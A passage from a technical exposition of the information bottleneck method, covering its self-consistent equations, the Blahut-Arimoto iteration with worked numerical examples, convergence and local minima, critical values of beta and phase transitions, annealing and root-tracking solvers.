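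As with the remote source, the divergence comes from the derivation, not from an assumption. Tishby and colleagues emphasise this and call the divergence the "correct" distortion measure for the bottleneck. But it depends on the earlier decision to measure relevance by mutual information. Kamatsuka and Yoshida (2026), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method*, replace I(T;Y) with the amount by which seeing T lowers a decision-maker's expected loss. The derivation is the same, except that the exponent now holds the expected loss, for input x, of the best decision given t. Logarithmic loss gives the divergence again, while squared error gives a different encoder. In their example, with three inputs, two symbols and I(X;T) of about 0.25 nats, the third input goes to the first symbol with probability 0.78 under mutual information and 0.94 under squared error. So the divergence is "correct"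 only relative to a measure of usefulness, and someone who cares about squared error has no reason to prefer it.

### Why this is not yet a solution

The first equation defines the encoder only implicitly, because p(t) and the p(y|t) in the exponent both depend on the encoder. Tishby and colleagues therefore call it a formal solution. To use it, one has to find an encoder that the right-hand side returns unchanged when p(t) and p(y|t) are computed from that encoder.

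Many encoders satisfy the equations, including some bad ones. If each symbol has the same probability for every input, all symbols give the same prediction of Y, all the divergences in a row are equal, and the equations hold at any beta. The trivial solution therefore always satisfies them, even at beta = 5, where the two-pair summary scores better (−0.951 against 0). Agmon notes that the equations are necessary but not sufficient for a point on the bottleneck curve.

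The trouble is that the objective may not be convex. A function is convex if its value at a blend of two points never exceeds the corresponding average of its values at those points. Such a function has no poor local minima where a search could get stuck. Blending two encoders entry by entry amounts to tossing a coin to decide which encoder to use and then forgetting the result. If T recorded the result, both information terms would be exact averages of their values for the two encoders, as the construction for the concave bottleneck curve showed. Forgetting the result can't increase either term, so I(X;T) and I(T;Y) are both convex functions of the encoder. But the Lagrangian subtracts one from the other, and the difference of two convex functions need not be convex.

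A difference of two convex functions can have almost any shape. *An Efficient Difference-of-Convex Solver for Privacy Funnel* (2024) uses this structure for the opposite problem, which contains the same two terms. Its method replaces the troublesome term with a straight-line approximation at the current encoder, minimises the convex function that results, and repeats. Huang and El Gamal (2021), in *A Provably Convergent Information Bottleneck Solution via ADMM*, split the bottleneck Lagrangian into entropies instead,

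(1 − beta) · H(T) + beta · H(T|Y) − H(T|X),

and treat p(t) as a separate variable. For beta above 1 the first term is convex in p(t). The other two together are not convex in the encoder, so the difficulty has moved without going away.

The four-input table shows that the objective is not convex. Swapping the names of the two symbols in any good two-symbol encoder leaves its score unchanged, since names carry no information. An equal blend of the original and swapped encoders sends every input to each symbol with probability 1/2, which scores 0. If the original scored −0.951, a convex objective would give the blend a score of at most −0.951.

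### Rate-distortion theory and the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

The method for finding self-consistent encoders comes from rate-distortion theory. There the user supplies a distortion d(x,t), the cost of representing x by t, and wants the smallest rate that keeps the average cost within a limit D:

R(D) = min I(X;T) such that the average of d(x,t) is at most D.

R(D) is a minimum over encoders, and its definition doesn't involve a target Y. Shannon showed that it is the lowest number of bits per symbol at which codes for long blocks can meet the limit D. For a fair bit with a distortion of 1 for each wrong value and a limit D of at most 1/2, the best encoder is again a random flip, with probability D, and R(D) is 1 − h(D) bits.

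With a price on distortion the problem is to minimise I(X;T) + beta · (average distortion), and differentiating as before gives

p(t|x) = p(t) · exp(−beta · d(x,t)) / Z(x).

The distortion in the exponent is now a fixed table of numbers, so only p(t) still depends on the encoder. Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut independently devised an algorithm for computing the capacity of noisy channels, and Blahut extended it to this problem. The extended version starts from a guess for p(t), computes the encoder from the formula, averages the encoder over x to get a new p(t), and repeats.

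For the fair bit, set beta to ln 9, about 2.2, so that a wrong symbol gets a ninth of the weight of a right one. Start from a poor guess in which the symbol 1 has probability 0.8. The successive values of that probability are

0.8, 0.640, 0.553, 0.519, 0.507, …

and they approach 0.5. The encoder approaches one that flips the bit a tenth of the time, which is the optimum for D = 0.1.

Convergence to the optimum is guaranteed here, provided that no symbol needed by the optimum starts with probability zero. The reason lies in an identity for mutual information. For a given encoder, let q(t) be any distribution over the symbols. The divergence D[p(x)p(t|x)‖p(x)q(t)] is smallest when q(t) is the true p(t), and its value there is I(X;T). One can therefore treat the encoder and q(t) as two independent variables and minimise

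D[p(x)p(t|x)‖p(x)q(t)] + beta · Σ p(x) p(t|x) d(x,t).

Each half of a round minimises this quantity over one variable with the other fixed. The divergence is jointly convex in the two variables and the distortion term is linear in the encoder, so every local minimum of their sum is a global minimum. Tishby and colleagues cite a result of Csiszár and Tusnády that alternating steps converge to this minimum.

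Wang (2026), in *Relaxation Kernel, Spectral Dissipation, and Global Convergence of Blahut–Arimoto Dynamics*, shows that near the optimum each round multiplies the error in p(t) by at most 1 − λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the optimal encoder. For the fair bit with 10 per cent flips, λ is 0.64, so the error should shrink to 36 per cent of its size each round. In the sequence above, it falls from 0.0193 to 0.0070, which is 36 per cent of its previous size.

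### The bottleneck version

In the bottleneck problem, D[p(y|x)‖p(y|t)] takes the place of d(x,t), and it changes whenever the encoder does. The natural remedy is to recompute it in every round:

```
given p(x), p(y|x), beta, the number of symbols,
      a starting encoder p(t|x) and a tolerance

repeat
    p(t)    =  sum over x of  p(x) p(t|x)
    p(y|t)  =  sum over x of  p(y|x) p(t|x) p(x) / p(t)
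    d(x,t)  =  sum over y of  p(y|x) ln[ p(y|x) / p(y|t) ]
    p(t|x)  =  p(t) exp( -beta d(x,t) ),  rescaled so that
               each x has total probability 1
until I(X;T) - beta I(T;Y) changes by less than the tolerance
```

The last update equation in the 1999 paper, for the new p(y|t), contains a misprint. It sums over y when it should sum over x. Because p(y|x) sums to 1 over y, the printed formula reduces to p(x|t), which is not a distribution over Y. The paper has the correct sum earlier, in its derivation, and *Agglomerative Information Bottleneck*, by Slonim and Tishby, prints all three equations correctly.

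The user sets the number of symbols, and the algorithm cannot raise it. A symbol whose p(t) is zero stays at zero because p(t) multiplies every entry in its column of the encoder. But if the starting encoder gives symbol 2 zero probability for x₁ and positive probability for other inputs, the next round makes its probability for x₁ positive, unless a label that is possible given x₁ has zero probability given symbol 2.

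### Running it at beta = 5

For the four-input table, we allow two symbols and start from a slightly non-uniform encoder, which assigns x₁ and x₂ to symbol 1 with probability 0.6, and x₃ and x₄ with probability 0.4.

Both symbols then have probability 0.5. Given symbol 1, the four inputs have probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, so that symbol predicts label 1 with probability

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.57.

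Symbol 2 gives this label probability 0.43, and the input x₁ gives it 0.9. The divergence of x₁ is 0.265 nats from symbol 1 and 0.491 from symbol 2. Multiplying by −5 and taking exponentials gives weights of 0.266 and 0.086. The new probability that x₁ goes to symbol 1 is 0.266/(0.266 + 0.086), or 0.755. The same steps give 0.700 for x₂, 0.300 for x₃ and 0.245 for x₄.

The two predictions were only 0.14 apart, but with beta at 5 that was enough to pull the inputs further apart. This makes the symbols' predictions differ more, which separates the inputs again. Here is the whole run, with information in bits:

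| Round | p(t=1\|x) for x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | p(y=1\|t=1) | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600, 0.600, 0.400, 0.400 | 0.570 | 0.029 | 0.014 | −0.042 |
| 1 | 0.755, 0.700, 0.300, 0.245 | 0.662 | 0.158 | 0.077 | −0.228 |
| 2 | 0.936, 0.883, 0.117, 0.064 | 0.789 | 0.568 | 0.257 | −0.718 |
| 3 | 0.995, 0.981, 0.019, 0.005 | 0.842 | 0.910 | 0.371 | −0.947 |
| 4 | 0.999, 0.993, 0.007, 0.001 | 0.848 | 0.965 | 0.384 | −0.956 |
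| Limit | 0.999, 0.994, 0.006, 0.001 | 0.848 | 0.969 | 0.385 | −0.956 |

At convergence, T carries 0.969 bits about X and 0.385 bits about Y. It keeps 95 per cent of the relevant information while using slightly less than half of the 2 bits that a full copy of X would take.

The optimal encoder is almost the two-pair summary, but slightly random. It sends x₂ to the wrong symbol about six times in a thousand and x₁ once in a thousand. Compared with the exact pairs, this randomness lowers I(X;T) by 0.031 bits and I(T;Y) by about 0.005 bits. The objective gives each relevant bit a weight of 5, so the loss in I(T;Y) counts as 0.027, and the randomness slightly improves the objective. The less typical member of each pair is misassigned more often because confusing it with the other pair harms the predictions less.

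### What the convergence proof gives

Tishby and colleagues proved that the iteration converges by extending the argument for rate-distortion. They treat the encoder, the symbol probabilities and the predictions as three independent variables. Write q(t) and r(y|t) for the last two, which need not match the encoder. The quantity to minimise is

F = D[p(x)p(t|x)‖p(x)q(t)] + beta · Σ p(x) p(t|x) D[p(y|x)‖r(y|t)].

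They call F the free energy, after the quantity in statistical physics that balances energy against disorder, with beta as the inverse of temperature. For a fixed encoder, the best q(t) is the true p(t), and the best r(y|t) is the true p(y|t). With these choices, the first term of F is I(X;T) and the second is beta times the loss, I(X;Y|T). F then equals the bottleneck Lagrangian plus the constant beta · I(X;Y). In the run above, F ends at 1.067 bits, of which 0.969 is I(X;T) and 0.099 is beta times the loss.

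Each distribution update in the algorithm minimises F over one variable while the other two stay fixed, so F never increases. F is also a sum of two nonnegative terms, so it is bounded below by zero and its values must converge. Kamatsuka and Yoshida give the same argument for their general losses, under an assumption that keeps the objective bounded below.

The algorithm is closely related to the method that minimizes a difference of convex functions by replacing the subtracted function with its tangent. Holding the predictions r(y|t) fixed replaces I(T;Y) with its tangent at the encoder that produced them. I(T;Y) is convex in the encoder, so the tangent lies below it. Because the objective subtracts I(T;Y), the approximate objective lies above the true one and touches it at the current encoder. Any step that lowers the approximate objective therefore lowers the true one by at least as much.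 The approximate problem is an ordinary rate-distortion problem, and the algorithm performs one Blahut-Arimoto round on it before updating the predictions, which gives a new tangent.

This does not guarantee that F reaches its minimum. F is convex in each of the three variables separately but not jointly, because the encoder multiplies the logarithm of r(y|t). The 1999 paper states that its proof does not imply a unique solution, and it compares the algorithm to EM, a standard method for fitting statistical models that has the same weakness. Zaidi and colleagues make the same contrast with rate-distortion. The global guarantee that holds for rate-distortion is lost here because the distortion changes with the encoder instead of staying fixed. Bruno and Vaccaro report that later variants of the algorithm have not restored this guarantee, and their proof that the general problem is NP-hard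 makes it unlikely that any fast method will.

Huang and El Gamal's algorithm treats p(t) as a separate variable, adds a penalty whenever it disagrees with the encoder's average over x, and updates p(t) and the encoder in turn. They prove that the algorithm converges to a stationary point for every value of beta, under assumptions that include p(y|x) being positive for every pair of x and y. At a stationary point, small changes to the encoder leave the objective unchanged to first order, but the point may not be the global minimum.

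### Checking one answer, and two bad starts

For the four-input table it is possible to confirm that the run found the global minimum. Agmon, following Harremoës and Tishby, notes that a finite bottleneck problem is also a rate-distortion problem with infinitely many symbols. Every possible prediction r about Y counts as a symbol, and the distortion between x and r is D[p(y|x)‖r], which no longer depends on the encoder. This larger problem is convex, so a test exists for its optimum. Introduce a new symbol with prediction r and a tiny probability. One Blahut-Arimoto round multiplies that probability by

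c(r) = Σ p(x) · exp(−beta · D[p(y|x)‖r]) / Z(x),

where Z(x) comes from the converged encoder. If c(r) is at most 1 for every r, no new symbol can gain a foothold and the encoder is optimal.

With two labels, r is a single number, the probability of label 1, so we can compute c(r) over the whole range. For the converged encoder, c(r) equals 1 at r = 0.848 and r = 0.152, the predictions the encoder already uses. It is lower elsewhere, for example 0.945 at r = 0.9 and 0.563 at r = 0.5. The encoder in the last row of the table is therefore the best at beta = 5 among encoders with any number of symbols. With hundreds of labels, r would range over a space of hundreds of dimensions, and finding the largest c(r) could be as hard as the original problem.

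A different start on the same table gives a much worse result. Suppose x₁ and x₄ go to symbol 1 with probability 0.6, and x₂ and x₃ with probability 0.4. Given symbol 1, label 1 then has probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.5, and it has the same probability given symbol 2. Each input is therefore equally close to both symbols, so the first round sends it to each with probability 1/2. Later rounds change nothing, and the algorithm stops at the trivial solution. The objective has fallen from 0.029 to 0, which is consistent with the proof.

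This endpoint is a saddle, from which the objective falls in some directions and rises in others. Leaning x₁ and x₂ towards one symbol by any amount would start the run shown in the table, since at beta = 5 a small lean of the right kind grows about two and a half times in each round. Rounding errors might eventually produce this lean, but a tolerance test would normally stop the program first. *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (2014) points out that a stationary point of the Lagrangian can also be a local maximum, which would be a candidate solution to the privacy funnel instead. A converged run therefore needs checking even when nothing in the output suggests a problem.

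Adding a little noise to the starting encoder makes it easy to escape a saddle, but local minima are harder to escape. A slightly different pair of variables has one. Let X be two fair bits, and let Y be a noisy copy of X in which the first bit flips with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.2. Beta is still 5, and the encoder can use two symbols. One solution of the equations encodes the first bit almost perfectly and scores −1.655, with 0.531 bits about Y. Another encodes the second bit with about 2 per cent errors and scores −0.415, with 0.256 bits about Y. If the starting encoder encodes the second bit with 95 per cent reliability and also depends slightly on the first, that dependence shrinks from round to round and the run ends at the worse solution.

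The lean dies out because the encoder already assigns symbols by the second bit. It favors one symbol so strongly for inputs whose second bit is 1 that a slight change in the symbols' information about the first bit barely affects the assignment. To get from one solution to the other, the encoder would have to pass through solutions with higher F, and the algorithm never raises F. With four symbols, it could keep lowering F, because each symbol could be split according to the first bit without losing information about the second. Whether the algorithm gets stuck at a solution can therefore depend on how many symbols the user allowed.

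The usual precaution is to run the algorithm from many random starts and keep the encoder with the lowest Lagrangian. To judge the results, researchers customarily plot I(T;Y) against I(X;T) for all starts and many values of beta and look for the upper edge, as Huang and El Gamal describe. Points below the edge are certainly suboptimal, but the plot cannot show that points on the edge are optimal, because they are only the best found so far.

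### First uses: words and documents

The exponential rule appeared before the bottleneck, in Pereira, Tishby and Lee's 1993 paper *Distributional Clustering of English Words*, which grouped nouns by the verbs that take them as direct objects. In the notation used here, X is the noun and Y is the verb. Most possible noun-verb pairs never appear even in a large collection of text, so raw counts are a poor guide to how likely a pair is. Grouping similar nouns can combine their evidence. One experiment took the 64 nouns that appeared most often as objects of "fire" in a year of Associated Press newswire and represented each as a distribution over 2,147 verbs. The first division separated things one fires, such as weapons, from people one dismisses.

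Pereira and colleagues chose the divergence as a measure of similarity. They gave reasons for it, among them that it makes each cluster's prediction a simple weighted average of its members' predictions, but they did not derive it from a larger objective. Their rule for assigning a noun to a cluster was

p(t|x) = exp(−beta · D[p(y|x)‖p(y|t)]) / Z(x),

which is the bottleneck formula without the factor p(t).

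The 1993 rule lacks the factor p(t) because it comes from a different objective. Pereira and colleagues made the assignments as random as possible for a given average distortion, which means rewarding H(T|X). The bottleneck penalises I(X;T), which is H(T) − H(T|X), and the extra H(T) produces the p(t). In the four-input run both symbols have probability 1/2 throughout, so the two rules give the same encoder. They differ when clusters have unequal sizes. If a program accidentally stores one cluster twice, the two copies together attract up to twice the weight of the single cluster under the 1993 rule, whereas under the bottleneck rule they share its p(t) and their combined weight stays the same.

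In 1999 Tishby and colleagues listed word clustering, document classification, neural coding and spectral analysis as applications. Slonim and Tishby tried the method on messages from 20 internet discussion groups, with X the word and Y the group in which it appeared. Their algorithm does not use the exponential rule during the search. It starts with a separate cluster for every word and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union loses the least information about Y. The loss from a merger depends only on the two clusters being merged, so each step takes little computation, though a large vocabulary still means comparing many pairs at the start.

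Slonim and Tishby began with 5,765 distinct strings from two groups with similar subjects, atheism and religion. Fifty clusters kept about 99.9 per cent of the information about which group a message came from, and six kept about 90 per cent. With all 20 groups and 5,148 strings, 50 clusters kept about 70 per cent. These percentages refer to the information in the observed word counts, so they measure how well the clusters summarise that collection, not how well they would sort new messages.

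On the four-input table, the merging algorithm first joins x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄, losing 0.007 bits each time. The only merger left would lose the remaining 0.390 bits, so two clusters is the natural place to stop. The result is the exact two-pair summary, at −0.951. Merging never splits an input between clusters, so it cannot reach −0.956 on its own. On the newsgroups, Slonim and Tishby likewise found that the hard clusters kept less relevant information than the soft ones for a given I(X;T), but made good starting encoders for the self-consistent equations.

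A merger is also irreversible, so an early mistake stays in every later clustering. Slonim, Friedman and Tishby addressed this in *Unsupervised Document Classification using Sequential Information Maximization* (2002) with an algorithm that fixes the number of clusters and moves one item at a time to the cluster where it fits best. It needs less time and memory than merging, and it always ends at a local optimum, a clustering that no single move can improve. Different starting clusterings can lead to different optima.

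## The same table as beta rises: when clusters appear and how solvers follow them

On the four-input table, a slight lean of x₁ and x₂ towards one symbol grew into two well-separated clusters at beta = 5. At beta = 1 the same lean would shrink to nothing, because no encoder does better than the trivial solution at that value. The change from shrinking to growing happens at exactly beta = 2.

### The first critical beta

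Start with two equally likely symbols that are almost identical. Symbol 1 predicts label 1 with probability 0.5 + d and symbol 2 with probability 0.5 − d, where d is small. For an input with p(y=1|x) = p, the divergences from the two symbols then differ by about 4d · (2p − 1) nats, and one round of the algorithm gives

p(t=1|x) ≈ 1/2 + beta · d · (2p − 1).

The four values of 2p − 1 are 0.8, 0.6, −0.6 and −0.8, and the average of their squares is 1/2. Recomputing symbol 1's prediction from the new encoder gives

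p(y=1|t=1) ≈ 0.5 + (beta/2) · d.

Each round therefore multiplies the difference between the clusters by beta/2. The difference shrinks to nothing if beta is below 2, and the clusters separate if it is above 2. In the first round of the run at beta = 5, d grew from 0.07 to 0.162, a factor of 2.3 instead of 2.5, because d was no longer tiny.

The table below shows how the best encoder changes with beta, with information measured in bits. The last column gives the number of rounds a very small difference takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.718).

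| Beta | p(y=1\|t=1) | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | never grows |
| 2.02 | 0.579 | 0.036 | 0.018 | 100 |
| 2.1 | 0.665 | 0.164 | 0.080 | 20 |
| 2.5 | 0.784 | 0.541 | 0.247 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.822 | 0.753 | 0.325 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.848 | 0.969 | 0.385 | 1.1 |

Everything changes continuously at beta = 2, but the prediction moves away from 0.5 in proportion to the square root of beta − 2, so its rate of change is infinite at the threshold.

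The calculation works for any table. Write the lean towards a symbol as p(t|x) = p(t) · (1 + εf(x)), where ε is small and f averages to zero over the inputs. One round replaces f(x) with

beta · E[ E[f(X)|Y] | X = x ].

In words, average f over the inputs that could lie behind each label, average the result over the labels that x could have, and multiply by beta. The averaging shrinks f, and some patterns shrink less than others. The one that shrinks least depends on the maximal correlation of X and Y,

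ρ = max E[f(X) g(Y)],

where the maximum runs over all functions f and g with mean 0 and variance 1. Ordinary correlation compares the values of X and Y as they stand, whereas maximal correlation first relabels both in the most favourable way. Averaging leaves a fraction ρ² of the best f, so the trivial solution becomes unstable when beta exceeds

1/ρ².

For the four-input table, the best f has values proportional to 0.8, 0.6, −0.6 and −0.8, and ρ² is 1/2. For the fair coin and its noisy copy, ρ is 1 − 2a, which gives the threshold 1/(1 − 2a)² again. For any finite table, ρ is the second-largest singular value of the matrix with entries p(x,y)/√(p(x)p(y)), which a computer can find quickly.

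### Unstable is not the same as beaten

Instability concerns only small departures from the trivial encoder. A very different encoder may already score below zero while every small departure still dies away. Wu and colleagues state that the initial slope of the bottleneck curve is at least ρ². The trivial solution therefore stops being the global optimum at β = 1/ρ² or earlier.

On the four-input table the two values coincide. The test from the previous section asks whether a new symbol, introduced with a tiny probability, could gain a foothold. For a symbol that predicts label 1 with log-odds 2s, its growth factor at beta = 2 is

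[cosh(1.6s) + cosh(1.2s)] / [1 + cosh(2s)].

Since 1.6² + 1.2² = 2², the power series of the numerator and the denominator agree through the s² term, and every later term is larger in the denominator. The factor is therefore at most 1 for every s, so no encoder does better than the trivial one at beta = 2.

With a biased coin, a useful encoder can exist while the trivial solution is still stable. Suppose X is 1 with probability 0.1 and the noise flips it with probability 0.1. The global threshold, found from the envelope, is beta = 1.81, but ρ² is 0.390, so the trivial solution stays stable against small perturbations until beta = 2.56. At beta = 2.03 the best encoder uses a rare symbol, which appears 5.6 per cent of the time and raises the probability that X is 1 to 0.95. This encoder scores −0.012, compared with 0 for the trivial solution. An algorithm that starts from two nearly identical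 symbols never finds it, because each round shrinks their difference to 79 per cent of its previous size.

### Learnability, and an estimate from a subset of inputs

Wu and colleagues call a pair X, Y learnable at a given beta if some encoder scores lower than the trivial solution. A pair that is learnable at one beta is learnable at every larger one, so a single threshold separates the two regimes. They prove that beta is large enough if, for some function h of the input,

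beta > Var[h(X)] / Var[E[h(X)|Y]].

The best h brings the right-hand side down to 1/ρ². The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the biased coin is learnable from β = 1.81, while no h satisfies the condition below β = 2.56.

Searching over all functions of an image is hard, so Wu and colleagues also restrict h to be 1 on some subset Ω of the inputs and 0 elsewhere. The condition then becomes

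beta > [1/p(Ω) − 1] / [Σ p(y|Ω)²/p(y) − 1],

with the sum over y. For the first two inputs of the table, p(Ω) is 1/2 and label 1 has probability 0.85, so the bound is 1/0.49, about 2.04. The first input alone gives 4.69. The pair's bound lies slightly above the true value of 2 because a subset treats x₁ and x₂ alike, while the best h gives them weights in the ratio 4 to 3. Wu and colleagues call the best subset conspicuous. It tends to be large, to have confident labels and to belong to a class that is rare elsewhere.

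To apply this to data, they fit an ordinary classifier to estimate p(y|x), sort the inputs by their predicted probability for each class, and search for the run of consecutive inputs that gives the lowest bound. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they corrupted about 20 per cent of the labels and predicted a threshold of 1.0483. The lowest beta at which their trained networks beat chance was 1.048.

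Measured and predicted thresholds sometimes differ more. With handwritten zeros and ones and 20 per cent of the labels flipped, networks learned nothing below beta = 3.25, whereas the formula for balanced classes puts the threshold at 1/0.36, or 2.78. Limited capacity may explain part of this gap, since the measured threshold depends on the model as well as the data. When Wu and colleagues cut the hidden layers from 512 units to 128, learning began at a higher beta, because a network that cannot tell two classes apart is left with the same uncertainty as one with noisier labels.

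### Later clusters and new classes

Once clusters exist, each can become unstable. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (Wu and Fischer, 2020) applies the same reasoning to an encoder that already carries information. For each symbol t, it replaces p(x) with the posterior p(x|t) and computes the maximal correlation ρ of X and Y inside that cluster. The encoder becomes unstable when beta reaches 1/ρ² for the cluster with the largest ρ.

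The formula also suggests a way to find transitions without trying every beta. The solver computes the optimal encoder at the current beta, evaluates 1/ρ² for that encoder, uses the result as the new beta and repeats. Beta rises until it reaches a transition and stops there. Increasing it slightly starts the search for the next one.

Wu and Fischer first tried this on a table with three equally likely inputs and three labels. The optimal encoder changed at beta = 2.0656 and again at 5.6233, exactly where the formula predicted. One input separated from the other two at the first transition, and those two separated from each other at the second, so each transition let T distinguish another class.

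Wu and Fischer then corrupted the labels on images of the digits 0 to 3, at a different rate for each digit. The method predicted three transitions. Networks trained at many values of beta learned the digits in the order 2, 3, 0, 1, from least to most label noise. The predictions matched the onset for 3 and 0, but the networks learned the digit 1 earlier than predicted. Wu and Fischer suggest that the cause is the gap between the true objective and the bound on it that the networks minimise.

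The CIFAR-10 experiment, with 20 per cent label noise, used 251 networks, one for each beta from 1 to 6 in steps of 0.02. The method predicted nine transitions. It located the start of learning well, and it predicted no transitions between beta values of 1.21 and 1.61, where both information terms rose smoothly. It seemed to miss some transitions at higher beta.

Nine is one less than the number of classes, and Wu and Fischer conjecture that a classification problem never has more transitions than that. If a transition means any beta at which the best encoder starts to use another cluster, the four-input table is a counterexample. It has two labels, so the conjecture allows only the transition at beta = 2. But two clusters always lose a little information about Y, and that loss must vanish as beta grows. Within the cluster that holds x₁ and x₂, ρ² is 0.0025/0.1275, or about 0.0196, so that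 cluster must split by beta = 51. Such late splits may be hard to detect in noisy images because the splits add so little information about the class.

The biased coin shows a second limitation of the formula. The best encoder changes at beta = 1.81, but the formula gives 2.56 for the trivial solution. Above 1.81, the two clusters of the new optimum are stable at every beta, so the formula gives no transition for this pair. It misses the change because the new symbol starts with zero probability and a prediction already far from the old symbol's.

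### Annealing and critical slowing down

Annealing solves the problem at a sequence of betas, starting each run from the previous solution. Forward annealing begins at a low beta with nearly identical symbols and raises beta in small steps, letting the clusters separate when they become unstable. A little noise at each step keeps the symbols from being exactly equal.

Raising beta slowly can avoid some of the bad local minima that trap a run at a fixed beta. In the example with two fair bits and two symbols, a run at beta = 5 could end up encoding the noisier second bit. A lean towards the first bit starts to grow at beta = 1.5625, and a lean towards the second only at 2.78. If beta rises slowly, the symbols already encode the first bit long before beta reaches 2.78.

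Reverse annealing starts at a high beta, where nearly every input has its own symbol, and lowers beta while clusters merge or disappear. On the biased coin, it follows the rare symbol down to a beta of 1.81, where that symbol's probability reaches zero, while forward annealing stays at the trivial solution until beta reaches 2.56. Agmon compares the two directions to learning and forgetting, in that discovering new relevant information is harder than discarding it. Neither direction guarantees the global optimum, and when the optimum switches abruptly between two encoders, both can stay on the old one.

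Annealing must also pass through the values of beta where the algorithm is slowest. At beta = 2.02, each round multiplies a small difference between predictions by 1.01, so the difference takes about 100 rounds to grow by a factor of e. Starting from predictions of 0.501 and 0.499, the algorithm needs more than 400 rounds to get close to the optimum at 0.579 and 0.421. In *Critical Slowing Down Near Topological Transitions in Rate-Distortion Problems*, Agmon, Benger and colleagues (2021) argue that the number of rounds diverges near critical points in both rate-distortion and bottleneck problems, an effect they call critical slowing down, a term from physics.

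The slowness can also produce wrong answers. When d is 0.01 at beta = 2.02, a round improves the objective by about a ten-millionth of a bit. A program that stops when the improvement falls below a millionth of a bit would return an almost empty summary and place the transition at too high a beta. Tightening the tolerance helps but requires many more rounds.

### Following the solution with a differential equation

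Annealing uses the previous answer only as a starting point. Agmon's root tracking also uses the direction in which the answer is moving. Let v stand for the predictions p(y|t) and the symbol probabilities p(t), and let B(v, beta) be the result of one round of the algorithm. A solution of the self-consistent equations satisfies v = B(v, beta). If v varies smoothly with beta, differentiating both sides gives

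(I − ∂B/∂v) · dv/dbeta = ∂B/∂beta,

where I is the identity matrix. This is a system of linear equations for the rate of change of v. Multiplying that rate by a small change in beta and adding the result to v gives an estimate of the next solution, which is Euler's method for differential equations.

On the four-input table, symmetry reduces v to one number, the prediction of symbol 1. At beta = 3 it is 0.822 and changes at a rate of 0.043 per unit of beta. A single large step at that rate down to beta = 2.5 gives 0.801. One ordinary round of the algorithm at the new beta moves this to 0.794. The true value is 0.784.

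Agmon adds such a round after every step for two reasons. An arbitrary set of predictions and symbol probabilities may not come from any encoder, and the extra round restores the Markov condition. It also makes the error shrink faster as the steps get smaller. In Agmon's test, away from the transition, halving the step roughly halved the error of the plain Euler method, but reduced the error almost to a quarter when the extra round was included.

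At a transition the method breaks down for the same reason that the ordinary algorithm slows. For a small lean in the four-input table, the matrix I − ∂B/∂v reduces to 1 − beta/2, which is zero at beta = 2, so the equations no longer determine a direction. Agmon therefore moves downwards from a high beta and treats each transition according to its type:

- When two clusters make nearly the same prediction, the program merges them. This happens at beta = 2 in the table.
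- When a cluster's probability falls almost to zero, the program deletes it. This happens at beta = 1.81 for the biased coin, and Agmon finds it the more common case in practice.
- When the matrix is close to singular but neither sign has appeared, the program replaces the two fastest-moving clusters with their average.

After each reduction, the program runs the ordinary algorithm to convergence with the remaining clusters. Removing the redundant cluster first avoids most of the critical slowing down. Agmon leaves abrupt switches between distant encoders to future work.

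Agmon tested the full program on a fair bit with flip probability 0.3, whose clusters merge at beta = 6.25. The program started from the exact solution at beta = 32 and lowered beta on grids of different density. With 20 or 100 points, it overshot the transition and kept two clusters below beta = 6.25. With 1,200 points, it got so close to the transition that the computed rate of change was about five orders of magnitude larger than at the start, and it switched to its rule for near-singular matrices. Still, the bottleneck curves from coarse grids were visually indistinguishable from the exact one.

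The curve is more accurate than the encoders because a good encoder assigned to the wrong beta still gives a point on the true curve. With two labels, each prediction is a single number, so an error mostly moves a cluster too far or not far enough along the right path. Agmon expects worse curves with three or more labels, where an error can also move a cluster off the path. The test was also easy in other ways, since it had one transition, two equally likely clusters and a known optimum to start from. The method needs that optimal start, and it relies on an unproved conjecture that the matrix is singular only at transitions once redundant clusters are removed.

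### What other solvers guarantee

With the wider class of losses that Kamatsuka and Yoshida allow, the alternating algorithm is still guaranteed only never to raise the objective, but the choice of loss changes the beta at which learning begins. Suppose usefulness is the chance of guessing the label correctly. On the four-input table, two symbols with predictions 0.5 ± d raise that chance by d, while I(X;T) grows only as d². For any positive beta, a small enough d makes the gain, weighted by beta, larger than the increase in I(X;T), so the threshold disappears.

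Huang and El Gamal prove that their ADMM solver converges to a stationary point, but the proof sets the number of symbols equal to the number of labels. This gives the four-input table only two symbols, so the proof does not cover it once its clusters need to split. One step of the proof also bounds every symbol's probability from below by the smallest p(y|x). An encoder that never uses one of its symbols violates this bound, as does the biased coin's best encoder just above beta = 1.81. The guarantee is therefore doubtful near transitions where a cluster vanishes.

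*Efficient and Provably Convergent Computation of Information Bottleneck* (2024) relaxes some of the constraints that link the variables and updates the variables in turn. They also converge, to a point that satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the first-order conditions for an optimum under constraints. A saddle point or a poor local minimum can satisfy these conditions too. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) proves convergence, with rates, for a variant of ADMM, but on a different problem in which the summary must reveal nothing about a private variable.

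Two other solvers address different difficulties. *Stable and Convexified Information Bottleneck Optimization via Symbolic Continuation and Entropy-Regularized Trajectories* (2025) deals with instability near transitions, where small disturbances can change the encoder a great deal. It follows the solution as beta changes and adds an entropy term to steady the path. Unless that term's weight is zero, the solver minimises a slightly different objective, and a smooth path may still be suboptimal. *Neural Estimation of the Information Bottleneck Based on a Mapping Approach* (2025) rewrites the problem as a simpler model with the same optimum and trains a neural network on it, though training may not reach that optimum.

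As expected from Bruno and Vaccaro's hardness result, none of these methods certifies a global optimum for an arbitrary table. For tables with few labels, the foothold test can still confirm an answer from any of them.

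## Gaussian variables: directions that switch on one at a time

*Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, 2005) gives the exact solution for one continuous family, even though an encoder for a continuous X must specify a distribution over T for every possible number or vector. When X and Y are jointly Gaussian, the best T at every beta is a linear projection of X plus Gaussian noise, and beta determines how many dimensions the projection has.

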